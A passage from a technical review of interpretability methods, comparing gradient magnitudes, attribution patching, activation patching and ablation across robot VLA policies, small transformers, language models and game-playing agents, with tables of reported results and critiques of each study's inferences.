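Here $A$ is the attention weight, $v$ is the value vector and $W^O$ is the head's output matrix. In π0.5, the instruction tokens' share was 25.6% to 27.9% on the LIBERO groups and about 1.7% on RoboTwin, a simulated benchmark for two-armed robots. In GR00T N1.7, it was 18.5% to 23.4% on the LIBERO groups and about 12% on RoboTwin. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the instruction contributes weakly compared with the images or the robot's state.

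Jiang and colleagues replaced π0.5's instruction with a random sentence. Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, left it empty. Shi and colleagues kept the instruction but blocked attention between text and image tokens, and from the action module to the text. Without these interventions, π0.5 succeeded at least 86% of the time on every group in all three experiments. The table shows its success rates with each intervention.

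| LIBERO group | Random sentence | Empty instruction | Attention blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 11.7% | 5.8% | 10.5% |
| Object | 64.9% | 31.6% | 46.0% |
| Spatial | 66.4% | 55.0% | 70.5% |
| Long | 78.6% | 56.6% | 71.5% |

All three interventions did by far the most damage on Goal, where the scene alone does not determine the task, and the least on Long, even though the instruction's share is almost the same in all four groups. On RoboTwin, a random sentence lowered π0.5's success from 72.8% to 48.9%. This loss of about a third is the same proportion as on Spatial and Object, where the instruction's share is about fifteen times as large as on RoboTwin.

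One likely reason is that the instruction can reach the action module indirectly. In π0.5's backbone, image and instruction tokens attend to each other before the action module reads either. When Shi and colleagues blocked only the direct route from the text to the action module, success stayed at 96.5% or higher on Goal, Object and Spatial. But success on Goal fell from 96.0% to 11.5% when they blocked only the exchange between image and text tokens. An image token can carry information from the instruction by the time the action module reads it, but that contribution counts as visual in the share.

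The blocking results for Long are harder to interpret. Blocking the exchange alone gave 0% and blocking the direct route alone gave 39%, but blocking both gave 71.5%. Losing more information should not help, so the single blocks probably also put the network into states it does not reach in normal use. The direct-route block also covers formatting tokens, and blocking only the instruction tokens lowered the score by just 1.3 points. Similarly, OpenVLA fell to 0% on every group when it had no access to the text, but that text includes a fixed question around every instruction.

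A policy may need an instruction and still not follow a new one. Given a random sentence as its instruction, π0.5 fails about a third of the LIBERO Object tasks. When Jiang and colleagues changed the instruction on these tasks to name a different object that was visible and within reach, π0.5 went for the new object in 13.0% of attempts and the original in 86.5%. For GR00T N1.7, the figures were 1.3% and 96.5%. On a real robot, π0.5 went for the new object in 10.8% of attempts and the original in 80.8%.

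Both magnitude and intervention tests indicate that π0.5 depends more on the image than on the instruction. Blocking the action module's access to the image tokens left success at 4% or lower on every LIBERO group. The two methods give different results for how the instruction's importance varies across types of task. Magnitude also cannot show whether the robot will follow a new instruction.

Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, examined which changes to an instruction's wording matter. For each layer of the action module, they used attribution patching to estimate how a change affected the model's error in predicting a demonstrator's commands, and checked a subset of layers with true activation patching. The two methods agreed closely for GR00T N1.7 (correlation 0.946) but not for π0.5 (0.089). For reversed directions in π0.5, such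 as "left" changed to "right", attribution patching gave the wrong sign.

In GR00T N1.7, reversing the directions in an instruction had some of the largest effects on the error but changed the overall pattern of activations relatively little. The study shows that wording affects the predicted commands, but because it used recorded demonstrations and no rollouts, it doesn't show whether the robot would go the right way.

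### A narrow band of layers

*Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains* (2026) traces the route from scene to action by activation patching in MolmoBot, π0.5 and MolmoAct2. In each of these models, the action module reads from every layer of the backbone. The test scenes contained two objects, such as an apple on the left and a banana on the right. The researchers copied what a backbone layer supplies to the action module in one run and inserted it into a run with a different instruction or with the objects swapped. They measured the shift in the planned movement as

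$$E=\frac{(\tau_{\text{patch}}-\tau_{\text{o}})\cdot(\tau_{\text{ref}}-\tau_{\text{o}})}{\lVert\tau_{\text{ref}}-\tau_{\text{o}}\rVert^2}.$$

The gripper's original path is $\tau_{\text{o}}$, its path after patching is $\tau_{\text{patch}}$, and its path when the instruction names the other object is $\tau_{\text{ref}}$. $E$ is 0 if the patch does not move the path towards $\tau_{\text{ref}}$, 0.5 if it shifts the whole path halfway there, and 1 if it shifts it all the way.

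| Model | Strongest single layer | Strongest three adjacent layers |
|---|---|---|
| MolmoBot | over 0.5 | nearly 0.7 |
| π0.5 | over 0.35 | over 0.7 |
| MolmoAct2 | nearly 0.3 | over 0.4 |

Most other layers had little effect on their own, but patching all the layers outside the strongest band together also moved the path noticeably. Shi and colleagues found a similar bottleneck by another method. When they blocked the action module's access to the image at the most vulnerable point in π0.5, success on Long fell to 4%.

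The researchers tested what the band carries by changing the requested object and swapping the layout at the same time, so that the new target was in the same place as the old one. If the band carried the object's identity separately from its position, the patch should have sent the gripper to the other side. But $|E|$ never exceeded 0.022. The action module seems to receive a target position already worked out from the image and the instruction.

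Patches inside the backbone showed where that place comes from. In early layers, replacing the token for the object's name could redirect the movement to the other object. In π0.5's middle layers, replacing the image tokens with those from a run with identical images but a different instruction could do the same. This supports the indirect route that the blocking experiments suggested. The same replacement had no effect in MolmoBot and MolmoAct2, where image tokens cannot attend to the instruction.

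These results also show that π0.5 can respond to an object's name, which it rarely did in the target swaps on LIBERO. Jiang and colleagues note that robot training data often pairs each scene with one task. A policy can then learn to infer the task from the scene, so its weak response to language may come as much from the training data as from the network's design.

The researchers then removed connections between the backbone and the action module in MolmoBot. They ran each version on the same 3,000 simulated episodes.

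| Layers the action module reads | Training | Success |
|---|---|---|
| All 36 | released model | 46.9% |
| 23 to 25 | from scratch | 46.7% |
| 24 only | from scratch | 45.6% |
| 24 only | adapted from the released model | 44.5% |
| 12 only | adapted from the released model | 17.8% |

Reading only layers 23 to 25 reduced computation by 33%, from 11.93 to 7.96 trillion operations per sequence of commands. The reduction comes partly from having fewer connections and partly from stopping the backbone at layer 25, since nothing uses the later layers. In π0.5, the same approach reduced computation by only about 5%. On a real robot, π0.5 succeeded in 67 of 100 attempts with three layers and 64 of 100 with all 18.

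A policy trained from scratch can learn to send information through whatever connection remains. The 46.7% therefore shows that three layers are enough, but not that the original model relied on them. The comparison between layers 24 and 12 is better evidence, because both versions started from the released model and had the same amount of further training. However, it tests only one alternative layer, and an early one. Testing layer 20 or 30 would show how precisely the patching had located the band. The patching covers only the first moment of each episode, before the robot grasps anything, but the restricted policies did complete whole tasks.

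### Testing internal features in full rollouts

Grant and colleagues set a stricter standard, counting an internal feature as a mechanism only if it has the same effect when they inject it into the network and when the robot runs through the task. In their main experiment, they recorded the action module's activations while π0.5 did one task, then wrote them into the module at every step of another task in a different scene. Across 1,968 episodes, the commands followed the recorded task rather than the current one 99.6% of the time.

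The direction of the change in activations mattered much more than its size. A random change of the same size at the same layers did no better than chance, and halving the strength of the injection did not alter the result. On a real arm, the injected activations made the robot do the recorded task in 26 of 26 attempts for one pair of tasks and 18 of 26 for the reverse, while random changes of equal size did so in 1 of 48.

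Grant and colleagues also moved the recorded task's object by 10 to 15 cm, and the arm went to the old position in 50 of 50 attempts. They conclude that the policy stores movements as fixed coordinates. However, they injected the activations at layers 16 and 17 of an 18-layer module, at every position that produces a command. Injecting them that late is close to replaying the recorded commands, which would send the arm to the old position regardless of how the policy normally finds objects. In the patching study, the location passed to the action module changed when the objects swapped places.

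Activations of equal size can also have different effects at different depths. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025) set the activations of OpenVLA neurons whose output weights favour words such as "up", "fast" or "slow" to fixed values. Across the same range of values, "up" neurons in early layers produced an average displacement of 0.007 along one axis, and those in late layers 0.086. Fixing "fast" neurons moved the gripper 28% further on average than fixing "slow" ones.

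Researchers still often use activation to choose which features to test. Grant and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on five VLAs and looked for features that were more active in tasks involving a given concept, such as an object or a type of motion. Removing one such feature had no effect on success in 28% to 92% of concept-task combinations. They attribute this to redundancy among features.

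The results also varied between models. At most layers of the action modules in π0.5 and GR00T N1.5, at least 40% of the removals cut success by 50 points or more. At almost every layer in OpenVLA-OFT (a version of OpenVLA with continuous commands), X-VLA and SmolVLA, fewer than 10% did. A feature's activity during a task is therefore a reason to test it, but doesn't reliably predict the effect of removing it. Dhamdhere and colleagues compared activation rankings with measured effects for the top filters of an image classifier, but none of these experiments does so for all of a policy's units.

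## Do gradients identify the internal components that matter?

A direct answer requires removing each component in turn, which Ye did with very small networks. Each was a four-layer transformer with four attention heads and an MLP per layer, for a total of 20 components. Nine of the networks had learned to reverse a list of whole numbers, and ten had learned to sort one. The training lists held three to seven numbers and the test lists eight to eleven. For each network, Ye picked a test length at which it got 20% to 75% of lists completely right, so that accuracy had room to fall.

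Ye ranked the components by the size of the loss gradient on their weights, then ranked them again by how much accuracy fell when mean ablation removed each one. The table gives Spearman's rank correlation between the two rankings, with zero ablation as a check.

| Task | Average, mean ablation | Range across networks | Average, zero ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversal | 0.72 | 0.59 to 0.82 | 0.73 |
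| Sorting | 0.27 | −0.18 to 0.64 | 0.34 |

Two unrelated orderings of 20 components give a coefficient between about −0.45 and 0.45 in 95% of cases. All the reversal networks are above that range, while seven of the ten sorting networks fall inside it. Ye describes the gradient in one of those seven, at −0.18, as "actively inversely predictive", but a single value that close to zero is weak evidence for this. The average of 0.27 over the ten sorting networks is too high to be chance, so the gradient carried some information about sorting too.

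Part of the disagreement may come from noise in the ablations. The starting accuracies are all whole percentages, which suggests about 100 test lists per network. If so, a single list changes the accuracy by about a point, and the ranking of components whose removal lowers accuracy by only a point or two is unreliable.

### Late heads and early heads

Ye calls a component a "Hidden Hero" if the gradient undervalues it, ranking it at least six places lower than ablation does, and a "Gradient Bloat" if the gradient overvalues it by at least six places. In the sorting networks, 66 of the 160 heads got one of these labels. If the gradient and ablation rankings were unrelated, about half of all components would get one.

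The stronger evidence is where these heads are. Each layer in the table has 40 heads, four from each of the ten sorting networks.

| Layer | Average gradient norm | Undervalued heads | Overvalued heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.139 | 6 | 10 |
| Second | 0.172 | 1 | 21 |
| Third | 0.093 | 7 | 4 |
| Fourth | 0.052 | 17 | 0 |

The undervalued heads are mostly in the last layer, and the overvalued ones are mostly in the first two. Ye suggests that early layers extract broad features while late layers perform the decisive sorting steps. Another, simpler reason is that gradients in the table are on average 3.3 times as large in the second layer as in the fourth, so ranking all heads together puts late heads near the bottom regardless of what they do. Ranking each head only against others in its layer would remove this bias, but Ye does not report that comparison.

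Ye also notes that head 3 in the last layer was undervalued in seven of the ten networks, and takes this as a sign that the head has a stable role. However, heads in the same layer differ only in their random weights when training starts, so there is no reason to expect head 3 to have the same role in each network. The 17 undervalued heads are spread over four positions, an average of about four each, so a maximum of seven is not surprising.

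### Removing several components at once

Ye then removed the two most extreme components of each type together. The table shows the average fall in accuracy, in percentage points.

| Task | Two undervalued components | Two overvalued components |
|---|---|---|
| Reversal | 36.4 | 10.1 |
| Sorting | 13.9 | 25.4 |

The result on reversal supports Ye's warning. The rank correlation was high, but some of the components whose removal did the most damage ranked too low by gradient. Deleting the components with the smallest gradients could therefore do a lot of harm.

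On sorting, ablating the overvalued pair together did more damage than ablating the undervalued pair. The gradient had ranked the overvalued components high, so its ranking was partly right about them as a group, and the one-at-a-time ablations were misleading. Someone who pruned a sorting network by its single-ablation scores would tend to delete this group first. The order of the two pairs could change in a repeat with new networks, because the results vary widely between networks, with standard deviations of 23.2 points for the overvalued pair and 9.4 for the undervalued pair.

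Ye attributes the sorting result to redundancy. Removing one overvalued component lowered accuracy by 3.1 points on average, while removing all of a network's overvalued components together lowered it by 43.8. Ye divides the second figure by the first and reports that the joint damage is 14 times what the individual results predict.

But if the components acted independently, the joint drop would be the sum of the single drops, not their average. Similarly, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, prove that the effects of patching orthogonal parts of a single internal state add up, to first order, to the effect of patching the whole state. The ten sorting networks had 35 overvalued heads, an average of 3.5 per network, so the single drops would sum to about 11 points. The joint drop is about four times that. If the group also included some MLPs, the sum would be larger and the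 ratio smaller.

A factor of four is still a large departure from additivity, though the size of the departure varies between networks. In one network, removing a single component raised accuracy by 0.5 points on average, but removing the whole group cut it from 73% to zero. In another, removing a single component lowered accuracy by 9 points on average, and removing the group lowered it by only 14, less than twice the average single drop.

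This pattern could also arise without the components compensating for one another. A list counts as correct only if every number in it is correct, and the network outputs whichever number has the highest score. Each removal could reduce the winning number's margin by the same amount without causing errors until the margin was gone. The two inputs in the earlier example, which each added 3 to a margin, behaved this way. Measuring the margin instead of the accuracy would help distinguish the two explanations.

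### Redundancy in language models

Researchers have studied redundancy more closely in language models, often using indirect object identification, a task in which the model should complete a sentence such as "When Michael and Jessica went to the bar, Michael gave a drink to" with "Jessica". In GPT-2 small, a few attention heads called name movers copy the correct name to the output. When researchers ablate them, other heads start copying the name, and heads that normally suppress it do so less.

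*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) shows that scores computed one component at a time on the intact network, whether from gradients or single ablations, can fail to distinguish a backup head of this kind from an irrelevant one. The paper's method recovered the documented backup heads by first removing a known set of heads and then ranking the rest by how much their ablation effects had grown. Ye's overvalued components differ because they had large gradients in the intact network.

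*The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) tests groups of attention heads for their role in induction, the ability to continue a pattern that appeared earlier in the text. It groups heads using only the network's weights, then separately mean-ablates the five known induction heads, the rest of their group, and the whole group. The effects of the first two ablations don't add up to the effect of the third, which the paper interprets as a sign of redundancy that tests of single heads miss.

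*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) disputes part of the usual account, arguing that some apparent repair comes from heads that already oppose the main heads in the intact network. If a main head contributes 5 to a logit and an opposing head subtracts 2 in response, removing the main head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 3 even though no backup has switched on. A gradient can in principle include this response, because the opposing head is already active.

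Many attention heads matter little on their own. The review *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) describes an experiment that removed heads one at a time from a six-layer translation model. Removing a head lowered translation quality substantially in only 17 of 48 cases. The critical heads included some with obscure attention patterns, and some heads with readable patterns were dispensable.

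### Attribution patching and activation patching

Ye presents the results as a failure of gradient-based attribution in general, but tested only the size of weight gradients. The results don't show whether attribution patching works. Several studies have tested that by running the real activation patches.

Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, scored edges, the connections that carry one component's output to another's input. On a task that involved completing documentation for Python functions, they plotted attribution scores against true patching effects. The $R^2$ was 0.27, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.52.

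Syed and colleagues infer from the best-fitting line's slope of 0.531 that attribution patching makes effects look about twice as large as they are, but the slope doesn't show this. In an ordinary regression, the slope is the correlation multiplied by the ratio of the two spreads. The correlation here is 0.52, so the ratio is about 1 and the two sets of scores are about equally spread out. Swapping the axes would give nearly the same slope and suggest that attribution patching makes effects look half as large. There is better evidence of overestimation for a few extreme edges. When Syed and colleagues gradually moved these edges from their original values to the replacements, the output changed quickly at first and then levelled off, so the initial rate of change predicted too large an effect.

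Despite the weak correlation, keeping the edges with the highest attribution scores recovered circuits that earlier researchers had found by hand. This method outperformed an established one that uses real patching on two of three tasks. Rough estimates can be enough to find a circuit because its edges only need to score higher than most others. Syed and colleagues acknowledge that the hand-found circuits are imperfect. But *Failure by Interference* (2025), a study of how language models balance parentheses, reports that the same approach produced circuits that accounted for too little of the model's performance in preliminary work.

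Attribution patching can also fail completely because of the output metric. One common metric is the KL divergence between the output probabilities before and after patching. It is never negative and is zero when nothing has changed, so the unpatched network is at its minimum. The gradient there is zero, so every edge gets a score of zero.

*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) compared attribution patching with activation patching in eight language models, using 100 pairs of sentences from the indirect object task. The table gives the Pearson correlation between their results. The residual stream is the running total to which each layer adds its output.

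| Model | Attention outputs | MLP outputs | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.979 | 0.195 | 0.753 |
| GPT-2 medium | 0.961 | 0.551 | 0.671 |
| GPT-2 large | 0.461 | 0.006 | 0.740 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.981 | 0.507 | 0.728 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.879 | 0.501 | 0.695 |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 0.933 | 0.717 | 0.684 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.395 | 0.471 | 0.230 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.942 | 0.910 | 0.391 |

For attention outputs, the estimate was good in six of the eight models. For MLP outputs, it ranged from excellent to useless. Much of the error in GPT-2 small came from the first MLP, which acts almost as a second word-embedding table, so replacing its output is a large change. In the residual stream, normalisation makes the response to a large replacement far from linear. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues raised the MLP figure for GPT-2 large from 0.006 to 0.956 by changing the rules of the backward pass,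 so the MLPs did have a consistent effect, which the original gradient estimate failed to predict. The curvature correction by Zhang and Wang, described earlier, is another remedy.

### How saturated attention hides a large effect

Kramár and colleagues looked for components that attribution patching had ranked low despite their large true effects. Many of those they found were the queries and keys of attention heads.

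Suppose an attention head chooses between two positions in a sentence, and moving all its attention from the first to the second would lower the output by 5. On the original prompt, the query's match scores with the two keys are 8 and 0, which the softmax turns into weights of 0.9997 and 0.0003. On the contrasting prompt, the first position has a different key, which would score −2 with the original query. Activation patching inserts that key into the original run and reruns the network. The first position's weight falls by 0.88, to 0.12, so the output falls by 4.4.

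Attribution patching estimates the change in the weight from its slope with respect to the match score, without computing the new weight. For two positions, this slope is the product of the two weights, or about 0.0003. Multiplying it by the change of −10 in the match score gives a predicted fall of 0.003 in the weight, and therefore 0.017 in the output. The estimate is about 260 times too small, and the key ranks near the bottom.

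The error depends on which run supplies the gradient. With the contrasting key in place, the head divides its attention between the positions and the slope is 0.105. From there, attribution patching predicts that restoring the original key will raise the output by 5.2, much closer to the true rise of 4.4.

The softmax correction described earlier would use the actual drop in the weight, 0.88, computed from the queries and keys stored in the two runs. Correcting all queries and keys takes less compute than two extra forward passes. In Pythia-12B, a language model with 12 billion parameters, the correction found most of the queries and keys that the uncorrected estimate missed on a prompt about which country a city is in.

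The other cause Kramár and colleagues identify is the cancellation between direct and indirect effects described earlier. For two of the three neurons with the worst errors, the direct effect was 5.35 and 12.2 times the total effect. The third neuron had no direct effect, so any cancellation must have occurred between routes through later layers. To catch such cases, they repeat the backward pass once per layer, blocking the gradient through that layer, and average the absolute values of the estimates. They call attribution patching with both changes AtP\*.

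Kramár and colleagues judge attribution patching favourably overall. In Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, it found the most influential neurons and attention components with less computation than any alternative they tried, and AtP\* did better still. These tests measure how many real patches a researcher must run to find the top components, but not whether the estimated effects are the right size or how often unimportant components score high. The tests also used small units, such as single neurons. Kramár and colleagues expect the linear estimate to be worse for whole layers, which helps reconcile their results with the low correlations for MLP outputs in the table above.

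### Evidence from policies

The evidence so far comes from networks that do not act in an environment. Ye's transformers process lists of numbers, and the patching studies used language models. Saturated attention should carry over to transformer policies because it follows from the softmax formula. A policy may also contain backup components, but the language-model results do not show how many. Ye's layer pattern was weaker on reversal than on sorting, so there is little reason to expect a particular pattern in a game agent or robot.

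The study by Wulff and Cangelosi gives more direct evidence about robot policies, although it used recorded demonstrations and did not let the robots act. It patched the output of whole attention layers. As described earlier, attribution patching agreed closely with activation patching in GR00T N1.7 and hardly at all in π0.5. Swapped direction words, such as "left" for "right", explain only part of the weak agreement in π0.5. Without those swaps, its rank correlation rose from 0.097 to 0.251, but its Pearson correlation stayed at about 0.1.

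At four of π0.5's layers, attribution patching estimated the effect of reversed directions at between 0.0002 and 0.0013, while the measured effects ranged from −0.05 to −0.35. Wulff and Cangelosi suggest that a threshold or saturation caused the mismatch, but they tested neither. The linear estimate can work in a robot policy even for whole layers, as it did in GR00T. Finding out which of the two models it suited required running some real patches.

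Li, Huang and Duan (2026), in *When Does Backpropagating Through Policy Memory Matter?*, studied policies that act in a simulator. Their main policy is a small transformer that flies a quadrotor drone along a moving path. It stores a representation of each step and reads the stored values later, for example to work out the drone's speed from past positions. The researchers trained it by sending gradients back through the network and the simulated physics.

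A gradient that reaches a stored value can continue along two routes. Suppose the policy stores $n=ws$, where $s$ is the drone's position and $w$ is a weight, and a later action is $a=un$. The position also depends on $w$, because earlier actions used the same weight. The derivative of the later action through memory is therefore

$$\frac{da}{dw}=us+uw\,\frac{ds}{dw}.$$

The first term, which Li and colleagues call representation credit, adjusts how the network writes its memory. The second, closed-loop credit, adjusts the earlier actions that brought the drone to that position. They trained separate policies, each with one term removed. Removing a term changes only the gradients, so a policy with the same weights still takes the same actions.

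For each route, the table compares the size of its gradient, as a multiple of the full gradient's norm, with the average increase in the drone's final tracking error after training without that gradient.

| Speed information | Representation: size | Representation: cost | Closed-loop: size | Closed-loop: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.21 | −0.2% | 0.11 | 0.2% |
| Slightly noisy | 1.74 | −0.9% | 0.81 | 6.3% |
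| Noisier | 0.66 | 12.6% | 0.66 | 16.0% |
| Hidden | 0.68 | 26.1% | 1.52 | 14.9% |

With slight noise, the representation route had 1.74 times the norm of the full gradient, yet training without it did no measurable harm. One term's norm can exceed that of the full gradient because terms that point in opposing directions partly cancel. In the formula, if $us=5$ and the second term is −4, the total is only 1.

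The figure of 1.74 does not exactly measure the gradient the experiment removed, because cutting the representation route also removes some mixed paths. These paths leave one stored value through the physics and end in the writing of an earlier one. They had a norm of 1.11, so the removed gradient could be anywhere from about 0.6 to 2.9 times the full one, depending on how far the two parts cancel. Even at the low end, the experiment removed a substantial gradient without hurting performance.

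With speed hidden, the closed-loop route was more than twice as large as the representation route, but removing it reduced performance less. This contrast is less certain, because the performance losses were nearly equal, at 20% and 19%, in a second set of 16 training runs. The losses also depend on training time. With the noisier speed readings, doubling the number of updates in eight of the runs raised the loss from 14% to 22% for removing the representation route and lowered it from 15% to 6% for removing the closed-loop route.

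Li and colleagues point out that a gradient norm describes one moment of training, while the harm builds up over the whole run. Their optimiser, AdamW, also divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate of that gradient's size, so a larger gradient does not produce a proportionally larger update.

These results concern the learning signal, not a memory's influence on a particular action. When speed was hidden, policies that could read their memory but received no gradient through it ended with 34% more error than the full policy, while policies that could attend only to the current step ended with 107% more. Reading the memory therefore mattered more than learning through it. Li and colleagues would have had to replace a stored value in a trained policy and rerun the step to measure how that value affects one action, which they did not do.

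## When does a magnitude proxy give an explanation the wrong grade?

Researchers who compare ways of explaining a policy need something to grade the explanations against. A gradient map is a cheap reference, but any error in the map becomes an error in the grade. The saturated policy from earlier shows how this happens. It goes left when its margin

$$m = 6\cdot\mathrm{clip}(x_1,0,1)+0.5\,x_2-2$$

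is positive, and in the current observation $x_1=2$ and $x_2=1$. Suppose one explanation names $x_1$ as the main reason for going left and another names $x_2$.

| Reference | Value for $x_1$ | Value for $x_2$ | Preferred explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the gradient | 0 | 0.5 | $x_2$ |
| Drop in $m$ when the input is set to 0 | 6 | 0.5 | $x_1$ |
| Average change in $m$ under small random noise | 0 | 0.04 | $x_2$ |

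Only removing $x_1$ reverses the action, but grading explanations by their overlap with the gradient gives full marks to the one that names $x_2$ and none to the one that names $x_1$.

The noise test in the last row is an intervention, because it reruns the policy with a changed input. It still prefers $x_2$, since noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 never takes $x_1$ off the flat part of the clip function. If small Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ falls on a set of inputs $K$, the output changes on average by about

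$$\sigma\sqrt{2/\pi}\;\lVert\nabla_K f\rVert .$$

A small-noise test therefore mostly measures gradient size and misses the same inputs.

The error is harder to notice when the explanation also comes from a gradient. A gradient map matches a gradient reference perfectly on every network, so the match doesn't show what would happen if an input changed. Agreement between two different gradient methods is only slightly better evidence. In the saturated policy, the plain gradient and gradient times input agree completely, and both give $x_1$ a score of zero.

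### Masking and noise tests for agents

Most tests for agents avoid this circularity by changing the inputs that an explanation ranks highest and rerunning the policy. *XRL-Bench* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2024) used four such tests on agents in six games. The test names in the table combine accuracy (A) or prediction gap (PG) with important (I) or unimportant (U) inputs.

| Test | What the researchers change | What they measure | Better score |
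|---|---|---|---|
| AIM | Set the highest-ranked inputs to zero | How often the action stays the same | Low |
| AUM | Set the lowest-ranked inputs to zero | How often the action stays the same | High |
| PGI | Add small noise to the highest-ranked inputs | Change in the output | High |
| PGU | Add small noise to the lowest-ranked inputs | Change in the output | Low |

They repeat each test with different numbers of changed inputs and report the area under the resulting curve.

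Three of the methods they compare use gradients: integrated gradients, GradientSHAP and DeepSHAP. GradientSHAP combines integrated gradients with SHAP, a family of methods based on Shapley values, and DeepSHAP passes the difference from a baseline back through the layers. The other methods are SARFA, the blur maps of Greydanus and colleagues, LIME, and the researchers' own TabularSHAP. LIME fits a simple model to the policy's responses near the current input. TabularSHAP trains a set of decision trees to imitate the agent and then explains the trees.

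These are the results for Cart Pole, in which an agent receives four numbers and pushes a cart left or right to balance a pole.

| Method | AIM (low is better) | AUM (high) | PGI (high) | PGU (low) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabularSHAP | 0.134 | 0.960 | 0.452 | 0.522 |
| DeepSHAP | 0.377 | 0.740 | 0.651 | 0.324 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.268 | 0.827 | 0.655 | 0.312 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.260 | 0.837 | 0.654 | 0.311 |
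| SARFA | 0.602 | 0.558 | 0.503 | 0.569 |
| Blur maps | 0.556 | 0.574 | 0.411 | 0.569 |
| LIME | 0.613 | 0.564 | 0.646 | 0.329 |

All three gradient methods beat SARFA, blur maps and LIME on every test. TabularSHAP did best on both masking tests, but its ranking was reversed on the noise tests, where noise on the inputs it ranked as unimportant changed the output more than noise on those it ranked as important. The saturated policy shows how both results can be correct, since setting an input to zero can change the output a great deal even if changing it slightly has no effect.

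The tests also disagree about the Breakout agent.

| Test | DeepSHAP | GradientSHAP | Integrated gradients | SARFA | Blur maps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIM (low is better) | 0.162 | 0.260 | 0.292 | 0.253 | 0.258 |
| AUM (high) | 0.630 | 0.655 | 0.652 | 0.270 | 0.387 |
| PGI (high) | 1.748 | 1.755 | 1.812 | 1.225 | 1.370 |
| PGU (low) | 0.347 | 0.384 | 0.364 | 0.991 | 0.621 |

Integrated gradients had the worst AIM score and the best PGI score. Xiong and colleagues conclude that gradient-based methods are significantly more faithful than perturbation-based ones on image games, and the table mostly supports this. In Pong, however, SARFA and blur maps had better PGI scores than integrated gradients and DeepSHAP. In a basketball game with 520 inputs, the three gradient methods had the lowest PGI scores (0.77 to 0.81), while SARFA, blur maps and LIME scored about 0.95. In Flappy Bird, zeroing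 the inputs that integrated gradients ranked highest preserved the action more often than zeroing those it ranked lowest (0.609 against 0.511). The same was true of every other method except TabularSHAP.

Some design choices may help the gradient methods. PGI and PGU use small noise, so they come close to measuring gradient size. The researchers also ranked inputs by both signed and absolute score and kept whichever gave the better result. The two rankings can differ greatly. If three inputs score 3, −4 and 1, the input scoring −4 ranks last by signed score and first by absolute score. SARFA and blur maps produce only positive scores, so they got one attempt at each test while the other methods got two.

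Zero is also a questionable replacement. One of Cart Pole's inputs is the angle of the pole, and an angle of zero means the pole is upright. Setting it to zero gives the policy a particular, very favourable angle rather than hiding the angle from it. An input already near zero can never look important in this test, even if the agent acts on it.

The results do not support gradient size as a reference, because XRL-Bench does not include a plain gradient map and its gradient methods all account for the distance from a baseline. Integrated gradients with a baseline of zero correctly rank the saturated policy's two inputs by the effect of removing them.

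### How the fill colour changes the winner

*Benchmarking perturbation-based saliency maps for explaining Atari agents* (Huber, Limmer and André, 2022) compared five methods that change the image and rerun the agent. The study trained DQN agents on Pac-Man, Breakout, Frostbite and Space Invaders, and tested the maps on 1,000 frames of each game.

Huber and colleagues' main test is a form of input degradation, which covers or uncovers an image step by step in the order a map suggests. A deletion test covers the highest-ranked pixels first, and the output should fall quickly. An insertion test uncovers the highest-ranked pixels of a fully covered frame first, and the output should rise quickly. Huber and colleagues used insertion, uncovering 84 of the 7,056 pixels at a time, and scored each map by the area under the curve. They avoided deletion because it too closely resembled how these methods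 make their maps.

They covered the frame with either black or with random noise. They measured the output as either the chosen action's Q-value divided by its value on the original frame, or the action's advantage, which is its Q-value minus the average Q-value over all actions. The table gives the Pac-Man results for two of the methods, each with two ways of changing the image. Here occlusion covers small patches and tracks the Q-value.

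| Map | Q-value, black fill | Q-value, noise fill | Advantage, black fill | Advantage, noise fill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion with black | 3.08 | 0.54 | 1.23 | −0.52 |
| Occlusion with grey | 0.32 | 2.98 | −0.13 | 0.44 |
| SARFA with black | 0.83 | 0.76 | 1.70 | −0.74 |
| SARFA with blur | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.23 | 1.12 |
| Random map | 0.53 | 0.85 | 0.06 | −0.22 |

With the Q-value as output, black occlusion is far ahead under black fill but does worse than a random map under noise fill. Grey occlusion does the reverse. The noise is uniform between black and white, so it averages to mid-grey, which may be why grey occlusion does well under it. Scores vary widely from frame to frame (the 3.08 has a standard deviation of 3.2), but the same reversal occurs in Frostbite.

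The best method also depends on which output is being explained. Under black fill, occlusion is best for the Q-value and SARFA for the advantage, which fits SARFA's purpose of separating the choice of action from the value of the situation. In Pac-Man, the other methods often highlighted the displayed score, a clue to how well the game is going, but none of the SARFA maps the researchers examined did.

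Huber and colleagues also ran parameter-randomisation checks, in which they replaced a network's trained weights with random ones, starting at the output layer, and redrew the map. A map that barely changes cannot depend much on what the network learned. The blur maps of Greydanus and colleagues changed little when the output layer was randomised. Covering patches with black instead of blurring them made almost no difference, but tracking only the chosen action's Q-value fixed the problem.

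One explanation is that the original blur score sums the squared changes in all the outputs. If a blur changes the last hidden layer by $\Delta h$ and the output weights $W$ are random, the expected value of $\lVert W\Delta h\rVert^2$ is proportional to $\lVert\Delta h\rVert^2$. The map can therefore still show where blurring changes the last hidden layer, regardless of how the output layer uses that change.

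A map can pass this check and still be wrong. In the saturated policy, giving $x_2$ a new random weight changes the gradient for $x_2$, so a gradient map passes for that weight, but it still gives $x_1$ a score of zero.

### Why rankings differ between studies

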